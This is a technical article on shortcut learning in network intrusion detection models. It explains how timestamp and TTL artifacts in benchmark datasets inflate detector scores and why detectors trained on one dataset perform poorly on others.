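### Start times in the third NetFlow version

Luay and colleagues added timestamps and packet-gap statistics (the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation in each direction) to the third version of the NetFlow benchmark datasets. Without start times, researchers could not put the flows in order or train models on sequences of them. The team set nProbe to keep the original capture times, which it would otherwise have replaced with the time of the conversion. They used the timestamp as well as the five-tuple to label each flow.

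Luay and colleagues then compared the distributions of the timing fields without training any detectors. In all four datasets, benign flows were mostly short. In UNSW-NB15, backdoors and worms had longer flows. In BoT-IoT, the denial-of-service attacks had flows of all durations, and their average packet gaps were more spread out than those of benign traffic. In ToN-IoT, there were distinct peaks at certain packet gaps for backdoors and for man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly relays traffic between two machines.

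Luay and colleagues interpret some of these patterns as attack tactics, such as keeping a connection open to steal data, but other explanations are possible. By default, nProbe exports a record at least every two minutes, so a "long" flow in these plots may be a two-minute piece of a longer connection. The benign flows came from traffic generators, so their short durations depend partly on the generators' settings. Luay and colleagues also caution that the same type of attack can have different packet gaps in different datasets.

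The start times also made the attack schedule visible. Luay and colleagues list what was staged on each active day:

| Day | UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | ToN-IoT | BoT-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all attacks | brute force | benign only | reconnaissance |
| 2 | all attacks | denial of service (DoS) | benign only | reconnaissance |
| 3 | benign only | DoS | benign only | reconnaissance |
| 4 | – | distributed DoS (DDoS) | scanning | DoS, DDoS |
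| 5 | – | DDoS | DoS, scanning | theft |
| 6 | – | web attacks | DDoS, injection, DoS | theft |
| 7 | – | web attacks | DDoS, password | – |
| 8 | – | benign only | cross-site scripting, password | – |
| 9 | – | infiltration | backdoor, ransomware | – |
| 10 | – | infiltration | man-in-the-middle, backdoor | – |
| 11 | – | botnet | – | – |

In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, no day has more than one type of attack, so a detector can identify the type of any malicious flow from the date alone. Telling attacks from benign traffic is harder, because benign flows continued on the attack days, but the date still helps. In ToN-IoT, for example, every flow from the first three days is benign. The researchers ran all the attacks side by side only in UNSW-NB15.

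### A detector that learned the schedule

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a detector that had learned this kind of rule. They were building a system to analyse evidence for investigations and trained a model on Kitsune, a public dataset of network attacks, using only ports, addresses and timestamps. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.984, which seemed too high for so few fields. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the separate classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.)

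To find the cause, they calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature pushed a prediction towards one class or another. The timestamp had the largest effect. Kitsune joins separate recordings, one for each type of attack, so a flow's timestamp indicates which recording it came from. Without the timestamp, the score fell to 0.662. Vela and Pellicer found no such leak in UNSW-NB15, even though it also contains absolute times. This fits the dataset's schedule, in which the attacks overlap.

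### Time windows as gates

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) studies the problem in much more detail, using CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a 2026 benchmark of 3,617,388 flows from a network of connected devices. Attacks make up 20.5% of the flows. The benchmark's makers recorded about 850,000 benign flows separately, before any attack. The other flows come from 126 capture files, 108 of which contain both attack and benign flows.

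The makers ran the seven types of attack one after another, in periods that did not overlap:

| Attack, in order of recording | Flows in its captures | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 960,657 | 61.79% |
| ARP spoofing (man-in-the-middle) | 70,915 | 86.08% |
| MQTT injection (false sensor messages) | 396,914 | 0.12% |
| Nmap scanning | 130,229 | 39.28% |
| Password guessing | 31,824 | 0.70% |
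| SQL injection (database commands in web input) | 105,107 | 32.17% |
| DNS beaconing | 1,072,347 | 0.15% |

Roy and Minu divided the fields into groups to measure the effect of each. The largest group has 55 behavioural fields, including bytes, packet sizes, TCP flags, durations and packet gaps. The others are six host identifiers such as addresses, two ports, twelve protocol and application fields, and six absolute timestamps. The study measures the effect of knowing the date, but because durations and packet gaps stay in the behavioural group throughout, it provides little evidence of how much these times depend on the laboratory.

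They trained four kinds of model: LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones; a random forest; a neural network with three hidden layers; and a linear classifier, which multiplies each field by a weight and adds up the results. They put 80% of the captures for each attack in the training set and the other 20% in the test set, so that related flows from the same capture never appeared in both. They repeated this with three random divisions and averaged the macro-F1 scores.

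| Model | All fields except timestamps (75) | Also without host identifiers (69) | Behaviour only (55) | Behaviour and timestamps (61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36% | 88.07% | 92.58% | 99.28% |
| Random forest | 89.11% | 89.09% | 92.59% | 97.37% |
| Neural network | 88.66% | 88.65% | 92.55% | 84.07% |
| Linear | 89.86% | 89.33% | 90.62% | 90.62% |

Timestamps helped both tree-based models, did nothing for the linear model and harmed the neural network. Roy and Minu explain the trees' gain with a formula, here slightly simplified:

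score = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> × [start<sub>k</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ end<sub>k</sub>] × [*x*<sub>j</sub> ≤ θ<sub>jk</sub> for each chosen field *j*]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, *t* is the flow's timestamp, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of rule *k*. The first bracket limits a rule to flows that began within a certain period. A tree can build this bracket with only two splits, one on whether the flow began after the period's start and one on whether it began before the period's end. The tree's other thresholds can then be fitted to that period, regardless of the benign flows recorded at other times.

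Timestamps improve the detection of ARP spoofing most. In this attack, the attacker tricks machines on a local network into sending their traffic through the attacker's own machine, so the resulting flows look much like ordinary traffic. LightGBM detected 35.66% of them from behaviour alone, and its recall rose to 99.50% with timestamps. Attacks made up 86% of the flows in those captures, so a tree that uses timestamps to isolate that period can flag every flow in it and be right 86% of the time.

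The recall for ARP spoofing is stronger evidence than the overall scores because it hardly varied across the three divisions, with standard deviations of 0.09 points without timestamps and 0.37 with them. LightGBM's macro-F1 on behaviour alone had a standard deviation of 8.18 points, more than the 6.7 points it gained from timestamps. The random forest and the neural network had the same standard deviation, so the variation probably depended on which captures were in the test set.

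A linear model cannot build a gate because it has a single weight for each timestamp field, so it can only treat flows as steadily more or less suspicious over time. Making later flows more suspicious would help with the benign traffic recorded at the start, but it would also raise the scores of the 2 million benign flows in the attack captures. The timestamp weights in the trained model were small, averaging about 0.26, compared with up to 5.92 for behavioural fields.

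The neural network's drop came mainly from denial-of-service attacks, where its average recall fell from 99.89% to 72.52%, with a standard deviation of 47.57 points. With three runs, those numbers fit two runs near 100% and one near 18%, so the model seems to have failed badly in one run. Its recall for ARP spoofing rose from 35.52% to 65.72%, so it also learned something from the schedule.

### Why separate captures did not stop the leak

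Keeping each capture entirely in training or test prevents a detector from recognising a particular recording session, but both sets still cover the same periods. All 43 denial-of-service captures came from the same stretch of the schedule. With about 34 in training and 9 in the test, a test capture usually falls between two training captures in time, so a gate built from the training captures covers the test captures too. Splitting the data by date would expose this shortcut, but with this schedule it would also leave some attack types out of training.

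Roy and Minu also tested LightGBM with the more common random split, which assigns individual flows to training or testing regardless of which capture they came from.

| Fields | Attack recall, separate captures | Attack recall, random split | Macro-F1, separate captures | Macro-F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 80.60% | 93.49% | 88.36% | 87.99% |
| Also without host identifiers | 79.65% | 93.65% | 88.07% | 88.00% |
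| Behaviour only | 89.25% | 94.45% | 92.58% | 88.65% |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.86% | 99.42% | 99.28% | 99.57% |

Random splitting raised attack recall by up to 14 percentage points. Roy and Minu attribute this to flows from the same session appearing on both sides, which lets the model memorise features of the session. The overall score did not improve, however. On behavioural fields, the detector caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, and precision fell from 86.78% to 73.44%. The test sets may also explain part of the difference, because a random split keeps each attack type in the same proportion, while the mix in a capture-based test set depends on which captures are drawn. With timestamps, the splitting method made almost no difference, because the periods are the same under both methods.

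Roy and Minu could not test these gates on another network because the benchmark has only one, but how trees work suggests what would happen. Every flow on a live network begins after the last training period, and a tree handles such a flow like the latest flows in its training data. In this benchmark, those come from the DNS beaconing captures, where 99.85% of the flows were benign, so a detector that relied on its gates would tend to pass new traffic, whatever it contained.

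### Clocks and window sizes in encrypted traffic

Similar shortcuts appear in research on encrypted traffic, where models are trained to identify the application or website behind a connection without decrypting it. Many of these models take the raw bytes of the packets as input, including a timestamp that TCP can attach to each packet to measure round-trip time. The leading digits of this timestamp barely change during a connection, so packets from the same connection resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the application.

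Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call a model's reliance on such values temporal overfitting. They count the TCP window size among these values because it changes with congestion and available memory during a connection. They first replaced addresses and ports with random values, then trained two models, ET-BERT and YaTC, to recognise ten websites from each of two datasets. When they also randomised the window sizes and the TCP options, which contain the clock values, and trained the models again, average accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.57 for ET-BERT and from 0.60 to 0.56 for YaTC.

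These drops are small compared with the effect of removing addresses and ports, which had already cut ET-BERT's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.51 and YaTC's from 0.90 to 0.62. The experiment changed both the clocks and the window sizes, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searched 19 public datasets for fields that match the labels suspiciously well. It compared raw TCP clock values with relative ones, which measure time within the connection. The relative values matched the labels less well, and the difference was greatest in datasets of malware traffic. This suggests that part of the raw values' match came from the clock's absolute setting.

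They also tested how much window size depends on the network by comparing recordings of the same applications on a stable 100-megabit connection and on a 10-megabit connection with about 200 ms of delay and 2.5% to 5% packet loss. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, was 2.36 for window size but only 0.06 for the length of the TCP data. The second and third NetFlow versions contain the largest window size in each direction, so detectors trained on those datasets can also learn this dependence on the network.

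When Wang and colleagues set the TCP clock values to zero, a decision tree's accuracy on a VPN traffic dataset fell from 91.3% to 87.7%, while a larger model's accuracy on a malware dataset rose from 98.0% to 98.4%. Each model was trained and tested on data from a single dataset, so these results cannot show whether removing the clock values helps on another network.

### Timing that belongs to the attack

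Some timing does come from the attack itself. An infected machine often contacts its controller at regular intervals to ask for instructions, which is called beaconing. The malware's own timer sets the interval, and the distance to the controller hardly affects it. If two packets leave at times *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> and spend *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> on the way, the gap at the recording point is

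(*s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)

A program that checks in every 60 seconds produces 60-second gaps whether the path takes 1 ms or 80 ms, if the delay stays constant. In the five-round-trip exchange, by contrast, each message waits for the previous reply, so the delay adds up. Timing that follows a clock in the attacker's program is therefore more likely to stay the same on another network than timing that depends on replies. Such timing isn't proof of an attack, because sensors and software updaters also run on timers.

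However, a flow record often cannot hold the evidence. If the malware keeps one connection open and checks in every 60 seconds, an exporter with a 90-second idle timeout records a series of almost identical gaps. With a 30-second timeout, each check-in becomes a separate record and the 60-second gap appears in none of them. Each beacon in Roy and Minu's benchmark was a single DNS lookup, so the gaps between beacons were also missing from the flow records. All four models detected 0% of the beacons from behavioural fields, which included the packet gaps within each flow. With the other fields added, the tree-based models and the neural network detected 27.78%, which Roy and Minu attributed to the attacker's address.

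Some attack patterns are visible only when a detector compares several flows. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025) reviews 44 publications and sorts their methods by how they treat time, from classifying each flow separately to following changes across many time windows. In one example, a machine connects to five different ports on another machine, one after the other. Each connection looks normal, but the sequence suggests a port scan. Parlanti and Catania conclude that methods that analyse sequences of flows or windows can cover the most stages of an attack, based on matching methods to a catalogue of attack techniques rather than comparing detection rates.

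A program needs timestamps to put flows in order and measure the time between them, but it can then delete the absolute times before training. Vela and Pellicer did this with three counts for each flow: how many different ports and machines its source had contacted in the previous 60 seconds, and how many flows it had sent. They counted only past or simultaneous flows, because a live detector cannot see future ones. With these counts, the macro-F1 for classifying Kitsune traffic into seven classes rose from 0.394 to 0.932.

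The improvement may be smaller on another network. The flows were divided randomly, so flows from the same scan could be in both the training and test sets. The counts also depend on the pace of the attack tool. A scanner that tries one port every two minutes never probes more than one port in a 60-second window.

When Vela and Pellicer tried the system on ordinary traffic from their own computer, it classified all 111 events as attacks. One cause was the count of flows, which made a computer that was busy during a 16-second recording look like the source of a sustained attack. They added a rate per second to correct for this, and a retrained model classified about 87% of the events as normal. Because they fixed two other faults at the same time, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rate.

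## Why does a rule learned on one network fail on another?

Training selects rules by how well they fit the training records, so a rule that picks out the laboratory's attack machines can do as well as one that describes the attack, or better. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In one example, a program trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the image. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate gave reasonably good predictions, but the program did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Similarly, the TTL in a flow record can reveal which machines sent the traffic, so a detector can learn to recognise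 the laboratory's attack machines instead of the attack.

### How a decision tree picks its first question

A small invented example shows how training selects such a field. The source network has 1,000 flow records, 100 of them attacks. The detector can use two fields, TTL and one that describes behaviour, such as the number of packets that got no reply. Each field has a threshold, and a rule flags every flow above it.

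| Rule on the source | Attacks flagged | Benign flows flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 98 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 0.951 | 0.966 |
| Behaviour | 80 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 0.667 | 0.727 |

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described a program that builds a tree by asking first about the field with the largest information gain, the same measure that put `sttl` first in UNSW-NB15. If a share *p* of the records in a group are attacks, the uncertainty about the label, in bits, is

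H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H is 0 when all records have the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly mixed. A question's gain is H for the whole group minus the average H of the groups it creates, weighted by size.

1. Before any question, *p* is 0.1 and H is 0.469 bits.
2. The TTL question creates a group of 103 flows with 98 attacks (H = 0.280) and a group of 897 flows with 2 attacks (H = 0.023). The weighted average is 0.049, so the gain is 0.420 bits.
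3. The behavioural question creates a group of 120 flows with 80 attacks (H = 0.918) and a group of 880 flows with 20 attacks (H = 0.156). The weighted average is 0.248, so the gain is 0.221 bits.

The tree splits on TTL first because its gain is almost twice that of the behavioural field. The gain formula ignores why a field and a label go together, and so do other formulas. The random forest that Sarhan and colleagues trained used Gini impurity, the chance that two records drawn at random from a group have different labels. In this example, splitting on TTL lowers Gini impurity by 0.166, and splitting on the behavioural field lowers it by 0.088.

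The tree can still split on behaviour next, but the split no longer changes any label. Assume that TTL and behaviour are unrelated among the attacks and among the benign flows. The flows above the TTL threshold with normal behaviour are about 20 attacks and 5 benign flows, so the tree still labels them attacks. The flows below it with suspicious behaviour are about 2 attacks and 40 benign flows, so the tree still labels them benign. In the other two groups, behaviour and TTL point to the same label.

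### How a neural network reaches the same rule

Training a neural network adjusts its weights in small steps rather than choosing a sequence of questions, and each step reduces the error on the training records. With the usual error function, the size of a record's contribution to a step is one minus the probability that the network currently gives to the correct label. In the simplest case, the network has one weight per field, and each field is coded as 1 above its threshold and 0 below. At the start every flow has a probability of 0.5, so the 98 attacks push the TTL weight up by 49 and the 5 benign flows push it down by 2.5, a net increase of 46.5. The net increase for the behavioural field is 20, so the TTL weight grows 2.3 times as fast at first. Once TTL classifies most flows confidently, those flows contribute almost nothing to later steps.

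LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a two-layer neural network. The correct label depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which is informative alone. In intrusion detection, an analogy would be traffic that is suspicious if it is encrypted on a port for unencrypted traffic, or the reverse. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label most of the time. The neural network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate, which suppresses learning of the correct rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to be very rare. When they are more common, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the neural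 network eventually also learns the correct rule, without forgetting the shortcut.

A neural network can rely on a shortcut even when other features predict the label just as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gave neural networks several features that each predicted the label perfectly, and the networks relied only on the simplest one. A detector could favor a single threshold on TTL for the same reason, since that is about as simple as a rule can be.

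Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, trained two tree-based models and two neural networks to detect password guessing on a university campus network, then tested them on a network of machines in several clouds. All four had an F1 of 1.0 on the campus data and between 0.56 and 0.66 on the cloud data. The researchers then approximated each model with a small decision tree to see how it worked. All four trees had the same top split, at a TTL of 63. Nearly all the machines that produced benign traffic on the campus had the same TTL, so the models treated other values as signs of an attack. Most of their errors on the cloud network were false alarms.

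### What changes on the target

The target network in the invented example also has 100 attacks among 1,000 flows, but its machines have different operating systems and positions in the network. No attacks exceed the TTL threshold but 100 benign flows do, so the TTL rule has an F1 of 0. The behavioural rule still flags 80 attacks and 40 benign flows, so its F1 stays at 0.727.

| Share of flows above the threshold | Source | Target |
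|---|---|---|
| TTL, attacks | 98% | 0% |
| TTL, benign flows | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| Behaviour, attacks | 80% | 80% |
| Behaviour, benign flows | 4.4% | 4.4% |

If *x* is the field and *y* the label, the failure is that

P<sub>source</sub>(*x* | *y*) ≠ P<sub>target</sub>(*x* | *y*)

The distribution of the field given the label has changed. In the table, the rows for attacks show the rules' recall and the rows for benign flows show their false positive rates, so any such change directly affects the detector's errors.

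Many methods for moving models between datasets assume a milder difference called covariate shift, in which the mix of field values changes but the chance of an attack at each value stays the same. For example, a busier network might have more long flows, with the same share of attacks among them. A rule learned on the source then remains correct wherever the source had enough examples. TTL violates this assumption because a flow above the threshold is an attack 95% of the time on the source and never on the target.

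*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label during training, beyond what the core features provide, but adds none once the model is in use. TTL in the example is slightly worse. It still has an information gain of 0.016 bits on the target network, but high values there point to benign traffic.

### A different share of attacks, or different attacks

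Scores can also fall for a detector that uses no shortcut.

F1 depends on the share of attacks, P(*y*), so it can change even if the fields keep the same distribution within each label. With the same recall and false positive rate, the behavioural rule's F1 falls from 0.727 to 0.258 on a network where 1% of flows are attacks.

New attack types change field values only in attack traffic. If half of the target network's attacks are of a new type that exceeds the behavioural threshold 10% of the time, recall drops from 80% to 45% and F1 drops to 0.486. The false positive rate stays at 4.4% because the benign traffic is the same. A new tool for an old attack can have a similar effect. When Beltiukov and colleagues switched to a different password-guessing program on the same campus network, F1 dropped to between 0.81 and 0.87 because their models missed more attacks. Retraining with traffic from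 both programs raised F1 to between 0.91 and 0.96.

| Difference on the target | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller share of attacks | unchanged | unchanged |
| New attack types or tools | usually falls | unchanged |
| Different benign traffic | unchanged | usually rises |
| Shortcut field has different values | can fall to zero | can rise sharply |

Real networks usually differ in several of these ways at once, so a single F1 score is not enough to determine which difference made a rule fail. Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately at least narrows down the possible causes.

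### Why a random split does not reveal the problem

If a random 30% of the example's records are held out for testing, the test set has about 30 attacks and 270 benign flows. About 29 of the attacks and one or two of the benign flows exceed the TTL threshold, so the rule again scores about 0.97. The random split gives the training and test sets the same distribution, including the accidental link between TTL and attacks. A same-dataset test can therefore detect a rule that memorised individual records, but not one that depends on the laboratory setup.

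Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The neural network could have classified the images by shape, by number of white pixels or by position, and all three rules would pass a test on similar images. It had learned position, which became clear only when the researchers moved the objects.

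In the benchmark that Roy and Minu studied, splitting the data by whole captures did not prevent the timestamp shortcut, and it would not prevent a shortcut based on the attacker's machine. One machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories, so its address and any fixed property of its traffic appear in both the training and test data.

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler et al., 2026) describes a similar case in a popular dataset for recognising applications in encrypted traffic. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of ports and protocol occur in no other application. Many studies split this traffic packet by packet, so packets from one connection are in both the training and test sets. Keeping each connection's packets in the same set would stop that leak, but ports would still predict the application.

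### Why more source data does not help

Ten times as much traffic from the source network would contain about 980 attacks and 50 benign flows above the TTL threshold. The information gain would still be 0.420 bits, and the tree would still choose TTL. A larger sample estimates the source network's behavior more precisely, but it doesn't remove the difference between the networks.

To test whether more data would help, Beltiukov and colleagues doubled the campus data without changing how they collected it. The four models' F1 scores on the cloud network were between 0.51 and 0.57, no better than before. Doubling a second campus dataset, which came from a more varied set of machines, raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.11. This suggests that extra data can help somewhat if the source is varied enough to weaken the shortcut.

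Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when it helps. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + *N* × bits per record that the rule leaves unexplained

where *N* is the number of records. With few records, the first term dominates and simple rules win. With many, the second term dominates and the most predictive rule wins, however complex it is.

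Both rules in the example are single thresholds, so they take about the same number of bits to describe. The TTL rule leaves 0.049 bits per flow unexplained and the behavioural rule leaves 0.248. The total description using TTL is therefore about 200 bits shorter for 1,000 flows and about 200,000 bits shorter for a million, so its advantage grows with more data. A complex behavioural rule could still give a shorter total. If it left only 0.01 bits per flow unexplained but took 10,000 more bits to describe, its total would be shorter than the TTL rule's beyond about 250,000 flows.

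The theory also predicts that extra data can do harm, since a neural network with enough examples can learn complicated cues that exist only in its training environments. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on pictures of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The neural networks changed which features they used as the theory predicted, although nobody has shown that the same amounts of data would cause these changes with flow records.

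Labelled target data make source data even less useful. According to a theoretical result in *Help Me Help You* (2024), once the target data alone bring the error below a certain level, even unlimited source data no longer help and may produce a worse rule.

### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Transfer can depend on which network the detector is trained on. If it were trained on the target instead and limited to one question, it would choose behaviour, which has a gain of 0.221 bits there against 0.016 for TTL. Its F1 would be 0.727 on both networks, whereas a detector trained on the source scores 0 on the target. This is because the TTL shortcut is strong only in the source data. A tree trained on the target with a second question could lose this advantage, because it could also learn that flows with a high TTL are benign there. It would then miss about 98 of the source's 100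 attacks.

Real datasets show the same asymmetry. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Layeghy and Portmann, 2022) reports an F1 of 94.83% when training on UNSW-NB15 and testing on BoT-IoT, but 4.90% in reverse, and uses SHAP values to link the high score to a single threshold on TTL. A shortcut can therefore transfer well if both datasets happen to share it.

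Part of such a gap can arise because F1 depends on the share of attacks in the dataset. With the same recall and false positive rate, the behavioural rule would have an F1 of 0.89 at the share of attacks in the second NetFlow version of BoT-IoT and 0.56 at the share in UNSW-NB15's second version.

A rule can transfer well in one direction and poorly in the other, even when the same rule is best on both networks. For example, the correct threshold for some field might be identical on networks A and B, but A might have few flows near it while B's flows are spread evenly. A misplaced threshold then causes few errors on A, so training on A leaves its position uncertain. In an example from *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020), a threshold that is off by a distance *t* causes an error proportional to *t*² on A and to *t* on B. Leaving out the constants,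 an error of 1% on A allows *t* = 0.1, which means an error of 10% on B. An error of 1% on B means *t* = 0.01 and an error of only 0.01% on A.

Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent, ρ. It is a number for which

*C* × (excess error on the source) ≥ (excess error on the target)<sup>ρ</sup>

holds for every rule the detector could learn. Excess error is the error above that of the best available rule, and *C* is a constant. A small ρ means that a rule that does well on the source must also do well on the target. From A to B, the smallest possible ρ is 2. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) explains the exponent in terms of data: *n* source records contribute about as much as *n*<sup>1/ρ</sup> target records. With ρ = 2, 10,000 flows from A are worth about 100 from B.

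The exponent can be below 1, which makes source data more useful than target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe suggest that this could happen with clean laboratory data and a noisy real-world target, which is an argument for testbeds. But this advantage holds only if the same rule is best both in the laboratory and outside it. Otherwise, the detector also has the error that the source's best rule makes on the target, and more source data can't remove that error.

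A study of chest X-rays suggests that datasets with clearly separated classes make poor training data for detectors that will be used elsewhere. In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) moved pneumonia detectors between five collections of X-rays, in all 20 directions, using unlabelled images from the target collection to help the models adapt. In all ten pairs, detectors transferred better from the collection where healthy and sick patients were harder to tell apart to the one where they were easier to tell apart. Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because it covers only five datasets, and nobody has established that the pattern holds for network traffic. If it does, near-perfect scores on the intrusion benchmarks would be a reason to doubt those benchmarks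 as training data.

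## How much detection is lost on an unfamiliar dataset?

Cross-dataset tests measure how badly these rules fail. F1 and accuracy depend on the share of attacks in the target dataset, so the loss is clear only when compared with the score of a detector that gives every flow the same label.

### Every source against every target

Layeghy and Portmann ran the most complete of these tests in *Explainable Cross-domain Evaluation of ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). They used the second NetFlow version of the four benchmark datasets, sampled a million flows from each while preserving the mix of classes, and merged all attack types into one label. They trained four supervised models on each dataset: a random forest, an Extra Tree classifier, a neural network with five hidden layers of ten nodes, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a neural network for sequences) of the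 same size. They kept the software's default settings because tuning can overfit a model to its source dataset. Each model then classified held-out flows from its own dataset and, without retraining, flows from the other three.

The table gives the F1 scores in percent, grouped by target. "Flag all" is the flag-everything baseline for that target.

| Target | Flag all | Source | Extra Tree | Random forest | Neural network | LSTM |
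|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.82 | **BoT-IoT** | 99.82 | 99.82 | 99.76 | 99.92 |
| | | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.14 | 12.91 | 91.83 | 54.74 |
| | | ToN-IoT | 24.42 | 46.75 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| | | UNSW-NB15 | 94.83 | 7.61 | 71.38 | 81.78 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 21.35 | **CSE-CIC-IDS2018** | 84.62 | 95.44 | 46.27 | 90.17 |
| | | BoT-IoT | 22.32 | 22.32 | 22.32 | 28.15 |
| | | ToN-IoT | 44.83 | 4.50 | 57.55 | 21.82 |
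| | | UNSW-NB15 | 17.47 | 7.70 | 34.89 | 14.20 |
| ToN-IoT | 78.04 | **ToN-IoT** | 77.63 | 77.33 | 93.98 | 76.38 |
| | | BoT-IoT | 85.50 | 85.50 | 85.50 | 83.65 |
| | | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 62.25 | 30.28 | 69.01 | 48.03 |
| | | UNSW-NB15 | 73.39 | 0.00 | 3.82 | 81.40 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 7.65 | **UNSW-NB15** | 91.73 | 92.17 | 90.63 | 92.82 |
| | | BoT-IoT | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.41 |
| | | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 9.63 |
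| | | ToN-IoT | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The average F1 was 88.0% in the same-dataset tests (in bold) and 31.8% in the cross-dataset tests, a loss of 56.28 percentage points.

Attacks make up 99.64% of the flows in BoT-IoT, which puts its baseline at 99.82%. Two of the four models scored exactly that when trained and tested on BoT-IoT, and a third scored slightly less. These scores don't show that the models can tell BoT-IoT's attacks from its benign flows. Three of the four models scored below the baseline when trained and tested on ToN-IoT.

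A detector that flagged everything would have averaged 51.7% over the four targets, compared with 31.8% for the trained detectors. Of the 48 cross-dataset scores, 34 are below this flag-everything baseline for their target.

A score below the baseline does not always mean that a detector is useless. If *p* is the share of attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

F1 = 2*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* + *p*)

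and this is higher than the baseline only if *r* > *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. On BoT-IoT, a detector would need a recall above 99.64% even if it never raised a false alarm, so a useful detector could easily fall short. On UNSW-NB15, where 4% of flows are attacks, a recall four points above the false positive rate is always enough. Eleven of the twelve detectors that came to UNSW-NB15 from another dataset missed that mark, so they were hardly better than guessing, or worse.

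### How much of the asymmetry is real?

In Layeghy and Portmann's most prominent case of asymmetric transfer, an Extra Tree classifier reaches an F1 score of 94.83% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but only 4.90% in the reverse direction. Flagging every flow as an attack gives 99.82% and 7.65% on the same two test sets, so a detector that had learned nothing would show a similar gap. The 94.83% corresponds to a recall of about 90%, but false alarms barely affect it because only about 3,600 in every million flows in the BoT-IoT sample are benign.

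Other pairs do show real asymmetry. All four models trained on BoT-IoT scored between 83.65% and 85.50% on ToN-IoT, but models trained on ToN-IoT scored between 0.04% and 46.75% on BoT-IoT. The share of attacks doesn't explain this gap, because the baseline is higher on BoT-IoT, which would have favored the models tested there. A detector trained on ToN-IoT could fail almost completely on BoT-IoT even though the two datasets come from the same laboratory and share traffic generators.

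Oddly, three different models trained on BoT-IoT got the same F1 as one another, to two decimal places, on each of the three unfamiliar datasets. They probably learned the same simple rule. For the Extra Tree classifier, SHAP values indicate that the rule is a threshold on the largest TTL.

Layeghy and Portmann also concluded that the two neural networks generalised better than the two tree-based models. The average cross-dataset F1 was 36.8% for the simple neural network, 35.7% for the LSTM, 35.9% for the Extra Tree classifier and 18.6% for the random forest. The random forest scored far lower than the other three, which were practically equal. The simple neural network lost the fewest points partly because its scores on the datasets it was trained on were lower. After training on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it scored only 46.27% on that dataset and did better on average on the other three.

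### Do unsupervised models transfer better?

An unsupervised detector in these studies learns only what benign traffic looks like and flags flows that differ from it. Layeghy and Portmann tested three: an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that are easy to separate from the rest; a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal records; and a faster approximation of that support vector machine. The three models' average F1 dropped by 28.33 points between datasets, about half the loss of the supervised models. Layeghy and Portmann concluded that unsupervised models generalise better.

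However, the two groups were tested differently. The unsupervised models scored very poorly on BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT with their original mix of attack and benign flows, so Layeghy and Portmann reduced each of the four datasets to equal numbers of both. Flagging every flow as an attack then gives an F1 of 66.67% on every dataset.

| Average F1 | Supervised, original mix | Unsupervised, balanced mix |
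|---|---|---|
| Same-dataset | 88.0% | 70.1% |
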